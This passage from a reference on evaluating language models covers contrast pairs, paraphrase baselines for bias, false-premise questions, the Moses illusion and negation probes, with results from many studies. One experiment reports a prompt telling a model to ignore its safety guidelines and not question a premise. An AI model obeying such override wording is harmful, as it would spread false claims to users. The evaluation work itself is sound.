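A rare name lowers both terms, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect. The contrast score was compared with others on thousands of true and false statements by measuring how often a randomly chosen true statement outscores a randomly chosen false one. For English, the figure was 72.5% for plain likelihood and 77.8% for the contrast. Asking the model to judge the statement and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False" gave 74.4%. Averaged over eight languages, this method did about as well as the contrast (69.4% and 68.9%).

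In forced choice, the model chooses between given answers, either by naming one or assigning it a higher probability. The order of the options can influence the choice. To control for this, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) runs each item twice, once with the correct sentence first and once with it second, and compares the combined log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers. It also repeats the test without the background text that makes one option correct. A model that still scores well above chance must be using some other clue.

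In free generation, the model writes its own answer, as it does for an ordinary user, which makes the answer harder to score. For example, a program that fails any reply to the Curie divorce question containing "1895" would wrongly fail "They married in 1895 and never divorced". A person or another model has to judge what the reply asserts.

Forced choice takes fewer resources than free generation, but it can indicate failures that hardly ever occur in free generation. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this with English-to-German translation systems in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. They deliberately tested two faults that the systems almost never produced in their own translations: replacing nouns with the vague word "Ding" ("thing"), and using the genitive case after prepositions that need the dative. They introduced each fault into copies of correct human translations,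 then compared the probabilities of the correct and faulty versions.

The smaller systems preferred the version with "Ding" in 5.3% of pairs and the wrong genitive in 8.8%. If they made these errors as often in their own translations, users would see them regularly. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from the output of commercial translation systems instead of human translations, the figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. The smaller systems had learned from the output of larger ones, not from human translations, so the human sentences were unlike anything they would write. We learn little about the sentences a system does produce by comparing two that it is unlikely to produce.

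Replacing human translations with machine translations also raised the smaller systems' accuracy, from 78.3% to 93.9%, on a fault that translation systems really do have. In these pairs, one translation reverses the meaning by leaving out a negative prefix, such as the "un-" in the German for "unexpectedly". Some of the gain may have come from easier sentences, because the researchers dropped machine translations that they could not check automatically. The study is from 2021 and concerns translation, so its figures do not apply to factual recall in current models, but its practical advice does. If a forced-choice test suggests that a model confuses "marry" with "divorce", the tester should ask the model an open-ended version of the question before reporting that users will see the error.

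Showing a model both members of a pair at once can cause the opposite problem by making the model look better than it is. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes (2026) collected 235 claims from articles about syntax and paired each with a false version based on drafts by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some pairs differ by a single word. One claim is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with an "absolutive" subject, and the false version has "ergative" instead.

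When GPT-5.2 judged the statements one at a time, it rejected 92% of the false ones but also 48% of the true ones. By Jiang and Zhai's rule, its pair accuracy must have been between 44% and 52%. When it saw both statements in a pair and had to pick the more accurate one, it picked the true statement 81% of the time if that came first and 78% if it came second. A model can pick the true statement even if it would reject both when judging them separately. Suppose it gives the true statement a 40% chance of being true and the false one a 10% chance. It will answer "false" to each but still pick the true one when comparing them.

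Catalán Gris and Gerdes conclude that the side-by-side format inflates performance, though they warn against comparing the scores directly, because choosing the better of two statements is an easier task. The format also produces a preference when both statements are true. Given two unrelated true statements, GPT-5.2 preferred the second 61% of the time. Putting the two members of a pair in separate conversations is a better test of what users encounter, since people rarely ask a question alongside a copy with one word changed.

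They attribute the rejected true claims more to caution than to missing knowledge. Consistent with this, when GPT-5.2 judged statements in lists of ten, it accepted more of the true ones (69%) but rejected fewer of the false ones (81%), as if its threshold for answering "true" had dropped. However, the study covers only one model and articles from one journal, and linguists of different schools may disagree about which claims are true. Its clearest lesson for scoring is that a model that is good at rejecting false claims may simply reject many claims, whether true or false. Fixes meant to reduce false answers can also encourage this tendency.

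### How many answers change after a paraphrase

A changed answer doesn't show that the meaning of the changed word mattered, because every edit also changes the text itself. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical question changes the patient's gender, but it also gives the model tokens with different frequencies and associations. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that these two effects always come together, which makes the edit a compound treatment in causal inference terms. They propose comparing the edit with a paraphrase that changes the text but keeps the meaning.

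Their first example uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender is medically relevant. They swapped the patient's gender in each question and counted how often the model's answer changed. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias in diagnosis. A version with 70 billion parameters changed its answer to 7.4% of the questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. That difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so some sign of a gender effect remained even after comparison with paraphrasing.

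The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed in paraphrases of medical cases from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama-3.1-8B on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word edit with a rewritten paragraph would therefore make the edit look harmless. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point, with up to 50 attempts at each. For one patient's question, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly" in a description of an ache.

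The flip rate misses changes that are too small to alter the final answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the full sets of answer probabilities before and after the edit, P and Q, with their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

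The sums run over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 gives about 0.71.

The test is paired, so each question serves as its own control. For question i, with original prompt pᵢ, edited prompt pᵢ′ and paraphrase pᵢ″, the quantity of interest is:

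Δᵢ = JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − JSD(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

JSD measures how much the answer probabilities differ between the two prompts. A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average Δ is above zero, which would mean that the edit changes the answer probabilities more than a paraphrase of similar size does. Because a flip rate is a single number for a whole set of questions, Yang and colleagues test it by resampling the questions at random, with repeats allowed, a thousand times and counting how often the difference disappears.

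They applied this to MedPerturb, a collection of 100 medical cases whose creators had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colorful language. With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After correcting for the number of tests, only five were significant, and all five involved the smaller model and colorful language, not gender.

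With 100 cases, a small effect could go unnoticed, and Yang and colleagues say that their negative results do not rule out an effect. Paraphrases by a language model may also change the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect. Still, comparing the edits only with the model's ordinary randomness would not have been enough. Yang and colleagues measured that randomness by sampling answers to the same prompt repeatedly. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded this random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

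The method can still detect a bias. Yang and colleagues gave two models from the Qwen3 family short biographies from a collection called Bias in Bios and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, which might pass for no bias at all. To see the direction of the change, they fitted a simple regression to the log-odds of "professor", that is, the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse":

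(log-odds after the swap) − (log-odds after the paraphrase) = β × d + error

Here d is +1 when the edit changes a man to a woman and −1 when it changes a woman to a man. The estimate of β was about −0.5, so changing the person to a woman reduced the odds of "professor" by nearly 40% relative to the paraphrase. The models usually gave their answers such high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed them.

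### When too few answers change

In most of these experiments the edit should not change the answer, so a high flip rate is suspicious. But replacing "marry" with "divorce" should change the answer, so in that test a low flip rate is suspicious. Suppose a model changed its answer in 14.9% of pairs when "divorce" replaced "marry" and in 14.1% when "wed" did. This would be strong evidence of a fault, because the model would be treating "divorce" much like a synonym of "marry", even though the same two figures gave no good evidence of gender bias.

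In one such check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", so that the correct answer changed. The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases after the swap, compared with about 3% after a paraphrase. The larger model changed its answer in 96% of cases after the swap and in none after a paraphrase. A model that responds properly to a word should show this pattern, with a flip rate near 100% for the answer-changing edit and near 0% for the control. However, the text stated the answer, so the check tested reading rather than factual recall, which may be less reliable.

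The paraphrases also matter for interpreting a single wrong answer. The next table shows invented results for three models that answered both questions about Charles and Diana, with each question asked in five wordings. The correct answers are 1981 and 1996.

| Model | Marriage question | Divorce question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1981 five times | 1981 five times | The model overlooks the word "divorce" |
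| B | 1981 five times | 1996 four times, 1981 once | One wording caused an error |
| C | 1981 twice, three other years | 1981 once, four other years | The model is unreliable about this couple |

All three models gave the wedding year at least once when asked about the divorce, so a tester who tried only one wording might have recorded the same failure for each. Only model A's wrong answers are good evidence that changing the verb caused the error, because the model answers paraphrases of the marriage question reliably and makes the same mistake on every paraphrase of the divorce question. Model C would probably have made errors whatever the verb.

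The same rule works for a large set. Say a tester has 200 couples who married and later divorced, and the model gives the right wedding year in all five wordings for 150 of them. The tester then checks the divorce answers for those 150. If the model repeats the wedding year in most wordings for 30 couples and gives some other wrong year for 15, the total error rate is 30%, but only the 30 repeated wedding years (20%) suggest that the model overlooked a word. The other 15 errors may mean that the model doesn't know when the couple divorced. The tester should also report the 50 couples left out, since dropping them limits the result to facts that the model recalls well.

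The Jensen-Shannon divergence is less useful here because it measures how far the probabilities moved but not whether they moved toward the right answer. Tracking the probability of the old answer is more informative. In the example from the first section, the probability of "1895" fell from 0.9 to 0.4, but it remained the most likely reply, so the word had an effect but was too weak to prevent the error. Tracking this probability requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. For those systems, the tester can ask each question many times and count how often the old answer comes back.

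Small sets have wide margins of error. With 200 pairs, Jiang and Zhai calculate a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points either way for a rate near 50%, and about 5 points for a rate near 85%. For the 150 couples in the example, the same calculation gives a range of 14% to 26% around the 20% rate of repeated wedding years.

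## Questions that assume a false claim

The couples in the last example did divorce, so every question about them had a correct answer. The Curies never divorced, so no year is correct, and the tester has to judge how a reply handles the false claim that they did.

### What a reply accepts

Linguists use the term "presupposition" for a claim that a sentence takes for granted. The question "In what year did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie?" presupposes that she divorced him. Answering "1903" accepts the divorce without stating it, because the answer is short for "Marie Curie divorced Pierre Curie in 1903". "Did Marie Curie divorce Pierre Curie?" doesn't presuppose a divorce and can be answered "yes" or "no". To correct the "in what year" question, a model has to say something the user did not ask for.

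The replies in this table are invented.

| Kind of reply | Example | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "They never divorced. Pierre died in 1906." | Correct |
| Refusal | "I have no information about that." | Asserts nothing false, but the user still believes in the divorce |
| Answer to the question the user may have meant | "The marriage ended in 1906, when Pierre died." | True, but the user has to work out that there was no divorce |
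| Bare date from another event | "1895" | Failure |
| Invented detail | "They divorced in 1903, after eight years of marriage." | Failure |

Refusals are the hardest answers to score. "I have no information" may be fine for an obscure couple. It is a poor answer about the Curies if the same model can give their wedding date and the year Pierre died, but it is still better than a false date.

People regularly answer the question somebody probably meant, and this is often helpful. If a user has merely confused two names, the answer to the intended question may be all they need. But a bare "1895" can't be excused this way, because the user can't tell from it that 1895 is the date of a wedding.

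### The Moses illusion in people

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark in the Bible. Erickson and Mattson described this effect in 1981. Their question and its correct version, with "Noah" in place of "Moses", form a one-word contrast pair.

Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates the designs and results of two decades of such experiments. In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people read questions on a computer screen for five seconds each. Four of the questions contained a wrong name, and on average people overlooked it 52.3% of the time. The researchers checked that participants knew the right name, so ignorance does not explain the errors. When the researchers turned the questions into true-or-false statements, the rate fell to 26.5%. With only four such items, both figures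 may depend heavily on the names Erickson and Mattson chose.

Their third experiment suggested that people tend to miss a wrong name when its meaning is close to that of the right one. Two sets of names related in meaning fooled people 35.8% and 33.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for names chosen for their similar sound. But Büttner calls the choice of names strange, and nearly all of the 13.5% came from a single item that fooled 53% of people. Later experiments provide better evidence. Van Oostendorp and de Mul found in 1990 that Dutch readers missed 29% of closely related wrong words and 16% of more distant ones. Hannon and Daneman reported in 2001 that people noticed 53% to 56% of closely related words and 64% to 68% of more distant ones. The effect also occurs outside Bible stories. Cantor and Marsh (2017) point out in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* that readers often fail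 to object when a text calls the Atlantic the largest ocean, even though they later show that they know it is the Pacific.

Verbs such as "marry" and "divorce" are also close in meaning, since both describe a change in two people's legal relationship. By this reasoning, readers should overlook "divorce" more easily than a verb such as "sue". However, most of the experiments changed names and nouns, so they are only indirect evidence about relation words.

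What a sentence takes for granted also matters. Brédart and Modolo showed this in 1988 by moving the wrong word into or out of an "it was" phrase. They worked in French, but English has the same construction:

- It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark.
- It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark.

The first sentence presupposes that somebody took the animals and asserts that it was Moses. The second presupposes that Moses took some animals and asserts how many. Readers who judged such sentences true or false missed the wrong word 9.2% of the time when it appeared in the "it was" phrase and 34.1% when it appeared elsewhere in the sentence. The task was the same in both cases, so this is fairly clean evidence that people check what a sentence asserts more carefully than what it presupposes.

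A 1993 experiment by Barton and Sanford came even closer to a one-word test. People read a short passage about an accident and then a question about where to bury the survivors. Sixty per cent noticed that survivors should not be buried. When "survivors" was replaced with "injured", "wounded" or "maimed", only 17.5% noticed the problem. Injured people are alive too, but the word "injured" only presupposes this, whereas "survivors" asserts it. Detection rose to 66% with phrases such as "surviving injured", which restore the assertion. Only 23% objected to the contradictory phrase "surviving dead", perhaps because people expect the dead to be buried. People also noticed the problem far more often when the accident was a bicycle crash (73% to 93% of the time) than when it was a plane crash (26% to 46%).

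Reminding people of the facts does little to help them notice a wrong word in a question. In experiments by Reder and Kusbit in 1991, participants who had just studied the relevant facts still missed 31% of the wrong words, compared with 35% for those who had not. Reder and Kusbit argued that people compare a question with their memory only roughly, so they don't notice a wrong word that fits well enough. Taking more care reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In a study by Van Jaarsveld and colleagues, participants told to put accuracy first missed 18.3% of the wrong words, compared with 32.9% for those who had to balance accuracy and speed.

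### The same kind of question put to language models

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, had freelancers write 50 new questions of this kind, because the published ones might have been in the models' training data. One asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia "located in Madrid" (it is in Barcelona), and another asked where on their bodies whales have their gills. The researchers gave the questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and about 450 people answered one question each.

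A reply counted as misled only if the model could state the relevant fact correctly when asked directly. After a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", for example, the researchers asked it in a new conversation where the Sagrada Familia is. If it got this wrong, they moved its first answer to a category for other errors. GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, was misled by 72% of the questions and identified the error in 18%. The people were misled by 64% and identified the error in 26%. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the follow-up check only for the models, so some of the people may not have known where the church is.

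Smaller models were misled less often, but they made other errors instead. These made up more than half of the replies from GPT-3-babbage, which often lacked the relevant fact or failed to parse the question. A model has to associate Gaudí with the Sagrada Familia before the question about Madrid can lead it to answer with his name. The later chat models detected most of the false assumptions in the questions, with 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for ChatGPT-4. When Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to check the question for invalid assumptions, GPT-3-davinci-003 detected 54% of them instead of 18%, so it already had the information to detect more than it did without the instruction.

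These were only false questions, without a matched true version. A model that objected to every question would have scored 100%.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using 54 questions from Hannon and Daneman, each in three versions that differ by one word. One question asks for the famous Charles Schulz comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white dog. The second version changes "dog" to "cat", a closely related wrong word, and the third changes it to "mouse", a more distant one. Cai and colleagues told the models to answer the question or, if they spotted an error, to say "wrong". They ran the experiment 1,000 times on each model.

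| Word in the question | ChatGPT said "wrong" | Vicuna said "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ("dog") | 0% | 0.2% |
| Closely related ("cat") | 13% | 2.2% |
| More distant ("mouse") | 17% | 1.7% |

A January 2023 version of ChatGPT never objected to a correct question, so its few objections to the altered ones were responses to the changed word. It missed more of the closely related words than of the distant ones, as people do. The difference was small and was no longer statistically significant after Cai and colleagues removed the items that earlier papers had printed as examples. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, hardly ever said "wrong". On average it objected more to the closely related words, but the statistical test found more objections to the distant ones, so its results are weak evidence about closeness of meaning.

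The low figures for ChatGPT are hard to reconcile with the 74% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported for ChatGPT-3.5. The questions differed, and the versions of the model may have too. The response format may also have mattered. Hagendorff and colleagues let the models reply freely, so a model could both correct the error and answer, whereas Cai and colleagues made them choose between an answer and the word "wrong". Neither result describes the models of 2026, but the difference suggests that a single test is not a reliable measure of how well a model notices false assumptions.

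The three-version design would suit relation words. Büttner wrote sets of three for verbs, such as the claim that too much salt "increases", "decreases" or "follows" the risk of heart disease. A tester could ask in what year Marie Curie married, divorced or sued Pierre. A model that corrects "sued" but gives a year for "divorced" is probably accepting the false word because it is closer in meaning to "married". A model that gives a year for both may give one in answer to any question that seems to ask for a date.

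### Falsehoods assumed and falsehoods stated

People miss more errors in what a sentence takes for granted than in what it states, and models may do the same. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of open questions with yes-or-no questions had already suggested this. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested the idea on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They replaced the right name in each of 25 well-known facts with a wrong one and presented each falsehood in Italian in five ways.

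| How the prompt presented the falsehood | Wrong answers out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Took it for granted | 18 |
| Stated it as a false premise | 3 |
| Attributed it to an invented source | 3 |
| Claimed that everybody agrees on it | 4 |
| Asked a leading question | 1 |

One of the prompts that took the falsehood for granted asked how many people live in "London, capital of France". The model got 16 facts wrong only when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, and one fact wrong only when the prompt stated the falsehood as a premise. An imbalance this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). The model answered all 20 control questions with true premises correctly, so it was not failing at everything.

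The comparison has a serious flaw, however, because the prompts differed in what they asked as well as in how they presented the falsehood. Most of the prompts in the first row asked about something else, such as London's population, while the other prompts ended by asking for the name that the falsehood had replaced. Davide and Collovà say in one place that every version asked the same question, and in another that the first kind asked about something else. The list of prompts supports the second description for most of the facts, although about six of the first-row prompts do ask for the missing name, as in "Who composed Mozart's Ninth Symphony?" The gap between 18 and 3 may therefore be due as much to what the prompts asked as to how they presented the falsehood.

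The tests don't include prompts that state the falsehood openly but ask about something else, such as "London is the capital of France. How many people live there?" Such prompts would separate the two explanations. If the model still failed to object, the change of topic would be the better explanation. The distinction matters less for ordinary users, because someone who assumes a false claim will usually be asking about something else.

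Davide and Collovà also estimated which words the model's intermediate calculations favored. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the right name was among the ten most favored words at some point in the later part of the model. When they removed the component corresponding to the wrong name, the model answered correctly in 11 of those 25 cases, though three answers got worse. Removing a random component of the same size never produced a correct answer. This suggests that, in at least some cases, the false name in the prompt kept the model from giving a correct answer it could otherwise give. These results come from one small model, and 18 of the 25 cases came from a single kind of prompt.

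The same study includes 124 pairs of prompts that differ by a few words, which are closer to the contrast pairs in this reference. In one pair, a user says he has rechecked his sums and asks the model to confirm that 1 + 3 makes five in one prompt and four in the other. Minerva complied with both prompts in 59 pairs, refused both in 43, and refused only the risky or false one in 22. But a program identified refusals by looking for particular phrases, so it could have counted a reply such as "It makes four" as compliance. The figures are therefore a better measure of how often the model refused than of whether it corrected the error.

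### Corrections that disappear inside a task

Larger and newer models usually correct a false assumption when it is presented alone. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still correct it when it comes with a routine request. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 short prompts with a false premise, such as that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity (he won it for the photoelectric effect), and reviewed each prompt by hand. They gave eight models each premise, first on its own and then with a background, a format and an instruction to keep to the task.

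For example, a user asked DeepSeek-V3.2 about the features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008". Given only the question, the model corrected the date, saying that the car reached customers in 2012. When the user said the answer was for a literature review and asked for formal prose in a set format, with nothing beyond what the prompt outlined, the model described the car's public debut in 2008.

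A language model sorted the replies into four classes. A strong correction pointed out the error, refused to answer, directed the user to the right information or said that the claim could not be verified. A weak correction left out or fixed the false part without saying so. Weak compliance accepted the premise with a hedge, and strong compliance accepted it as fact. The model was told what was false in each premise, and in a sample of 200 replies it agreed with people 93.5% of the time on whether the reply was a correction. Counting a refusal as a strong correction is generous, since the user may learn nothing about the error.

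The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Corrected the premise on its own | Strong compliance in at least one of up to ten contexts | Strong compliance in one combined context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

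The "at least one" figures exclude premises that the model failed to correct when they appeared on their own, while the combined-context figures cover all 300 premises. Qwen3.5-Plus had the lowest "at least one" rate of the eight models, at 19.3%, and two much smaller open models had rates of 46% and 47%.

The "at least one" figures, Chen and colleagues' main result, overstate how often an individual user would meet the problem. A model that accepts a false premise 20% of the time, independently in each context, has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of accepting it at least once in ten tries. The combined-context figures are a better guide to a single request, and for GPT-5.1 they are about a third as high. They still show a large effect, because without added context GPT-5.1 fully accepted only 0.7% of the premises and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 3.3%.

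Some of the requests were routine and only set a format or a word limit. Others included the instruction "no disclaimers", which comes close to asking the model not to correct anything. In a further experiment with a 50-word limit, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10.3% of the premises with no instruction about the scope of the reply and 18.3% with a mild one. The rate rose to 61.0% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and to 90.0% when the user asked the model to state the claim as fact without caveats. It was only 38.0% when the user told the model to ignore its safety guidelines and not to question the premise, perhaps because such wording resembles an attack that developers train models to resist. At the highest rates, the model was following an explicit instruction, which is a different fault from overlooking the error, though the difference hardly helps anyone who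 later reads the text.

Lack of space does not explain the effect either, at least for Gemini 3 Flash. It fully accepted 14.7% of the premises with no word limit, 29.3% with a 50-word limit, and 39.5% with a 3,000-word limit, which leaves plenty of room for a one-sentence correction. GPT-5.1, however, accepted about as many premises with a 3,000-word limit (11.7%) as with no limit (11.3%).

Chen and colleagues argue that the models still register the error when they fail to correct it. Their evidence comes from 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B, one of the small models, corrected when they appeared alone but accepted when they were part of a task. The model's internal representation of the false words was almost identical in the two settings, and it gave low probability to the same words in both. This is limited evidence, because the same words would be expected to produce similar measurements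 even if the model had not registered anything wrong. A comparison with true versions of the premises would show whether the low probability was related to falsehood. The stronger evidence is that the model corrected the same claims when nothing else was in the prompt.

The type of falsehood seems to matter too. Qwen3.5-9B fully accepted 68% of premises about product versions that did not exist, 49% of those about events that never happened (the type closest to the Curies' divorce) and 28% of those that credited the wrong person. Each category contains between 38 and 85 premises, and some premises belong to more than one category. Errors on the first type are also understandable, since a company may have released a new version after the model's training ended, and the most the model can accurately say is that it doesn't know of such a version.

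These experiments, run between January and March 2026, compare one false premise in different settings. They are not one-word contrast pairs, because none of the false premises is paired with a true version. A tester could create a true version by changing 2008 to 2012 in the question about the Model S.

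## Claims that one word makes true or false

The questions about London and the Model S each included a false claim in a request for something else. A tester can also give the model the claim itself, as a statement to finish or judge. Adding the word "not" can make a true statement false.

### "Birds cannot fly"

Early language models did badly on such claims. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) had models supply the missing word in factual sentences such as "Birds can …". They added a negation to each sentence template by hand and compared the answers of two versions of ELMo, two of BERT and one of Transformer-XL. BERT-large completed both "Birds can …" and "Birds cannot …" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". It did better with "Lexus is owned by …", where adding "not" changed its answer from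 "Toyota" to "Ferrari".

The largest group had about 20,000 facts. Adding the negation left BERT-large's first choice unchanged for 45% of them, and the larger ELMo model's unchanged for 89%. These percentages are not error rates, because they include facts that the model got wrong without the negation. If a model wrongly completes "was born in" with "Kiev", repeating "Kiev" after "was not born in" produces a true statement.

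Kassner and Schütze also compared how each model ranked all the possible answers. To see how much a ranking normally changes, they replaced the subject instead of adding "not", for example turning a sentence about Einstein's birthplace into one about Newton's. In all but two groups of facts, the new name changed the ranking more than "not" did.

Their second test put a misleading word, or misprime, in front of the sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can …". This is an answer-preserving edit. They used only sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how far accuracy fell on the largest group, which has 7,034 sentences.

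| Word placed before "Munich is located in …" | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 22.1 |
| The answer to another question of the same kind ("Somalia?") | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly ("Prussia?") | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 |

Adding a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly to 386 sentences about birthplaces eliminated nearly all its correct answers. BERT therefore had both faults that Jia and Liang described. It failed to adjust for a word that reversed the meaning, and it changed its answers in response to a word that should have made no difference.

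BERT could learn negation. After Kassner and Schütze trained it to label simple artificial sentences as true or false, it classified new ones perfectly. But according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Truong and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models responded to negation no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions.

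### What current models do with "not"

Language models still often repeat an answer after "not" has made it wrong. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took items from six existing collections and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", so any city except Madrid is correct. They counted how often each of eight models repeated its original answer on items it had first answered correctly. The table gives the results for five of the models.

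| Model | Repeated answers, factual questions | Repeated answers, factual statements to complete | Average over all collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8% | 55.2% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.6% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 86.5% | 71.1% |

The average for Llama leaves out two sets of questions about images because Llama cannot process images. When the models did change their answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

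All eight models repeated the original answer more often when completing a statement, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not …", than when answering a question. The statements and questions test different facts, so the form of the prompt may not be the only reason. The failure also occurs outside factual recall. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 65.1% of its answers on puzzles about invented people and places, and 26.3% on one of the collections about images.

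Among the six open models, higher confidence in the original answer was associated with repeating it more often. Most models also favored one particular answer of each type when the question contained "not". For example, a model that favors "Paris" will do well on the negated question about Spain but badly on the one about France.

GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions and judged the answers as well as taking the test. Its judging was probably sound, since it agreed with the majority of three researchers in 98% of the cases they checked for repetition, though these all came from one Gemma model. The oddness of the questions is a bigger concern. Yoon and colleagues told the screening model not to reject a question for being unusual, and few people ask what is not the capital of Spain. Someone who does may have mistyped, in which case "Madrid" is a sensible guess at what they want. Errors on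 the statements are harder to excuse, because a model that completes "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not …" with "association football player" has written a false sentence.

Even when a model gives the wrong answer, "not" usually has some effect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong word, here "mammal" and "frog". The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of the prompts without a negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with one. Their second measure, sensitivity, is the share of pairs in which

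log [P(mammal) / P(frog)]

is higher with "not" than without it. This was 95% to 98%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "frog" is 100 times as probable as "mammal" without "not" and twice as probable with it. The model has responded strongly to "not" and still gives the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of "1895".

Recent models no longer show the old failure in at least one kind of test. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models logic problems with missing information and specified how they should interpret "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem, and their written reasoning indicated that they had applied the specified meaning correctly. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 repeated about 40% of its answers in the test by Yoon and colleagues. The difference may be due to extended reasoning, the explicit instructions or the more natural task. Running the same negated questions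 with and without extended reasoning would help to separate these explanations.

Tests of current models that swap opposites, such as "rise" and "fall", are hard to find. One of the closest is *NumPert* (2025), which alters the numbers in claims and asks models whether the claims are true. Edits that made a true claim false generally caused more errors than edits that kept it true, such as replacing an exact figure with a range. No model did best throughout, though Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B came closest. Prompts that prepared the models for altered numbers helped a little with the false claims but often led the models to reject true ones.

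### One wrong phrase in a scientific answer

An error can be harder to locate in a paragraph than in a single sentence. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) collected answers from AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, and had a language model make one claim in each answer false. The model either negated a sentence or replaced a term throughout the answer. For example, it changed "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a passage about what cells copy when they replicate.

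Expert annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, contradicted the scientific consensus and had the error marked precisely. In a batch of 400, they accepted just under 60%. The final collection has 1,001 question–answer pairs, with 527 negations and 474 replacements. When three annotators judged the same 100 samples, they agreed about 73% of the time, so some of the marked errors may be debatable.

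The nine models belong to the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and GPT-4o families, and none is among the leading models of 2026. They judged single answers, compared the original answer with the altered one, and tried to quote the words that were wrong. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models. Guessing would give about 50% in the first two columns.

| Model | Judging one answer | Comparing two | Locating a negated sentence | Locating a replaced term |
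|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 60% | 66% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 59% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 56% | 61% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 71% | 44% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 50% | 69% | 13% |

Models with similar scores on single answers can make opposite errors. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90% of the altered answers, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini flagged only 41% of the altered answers and about 18% of the correct ones.

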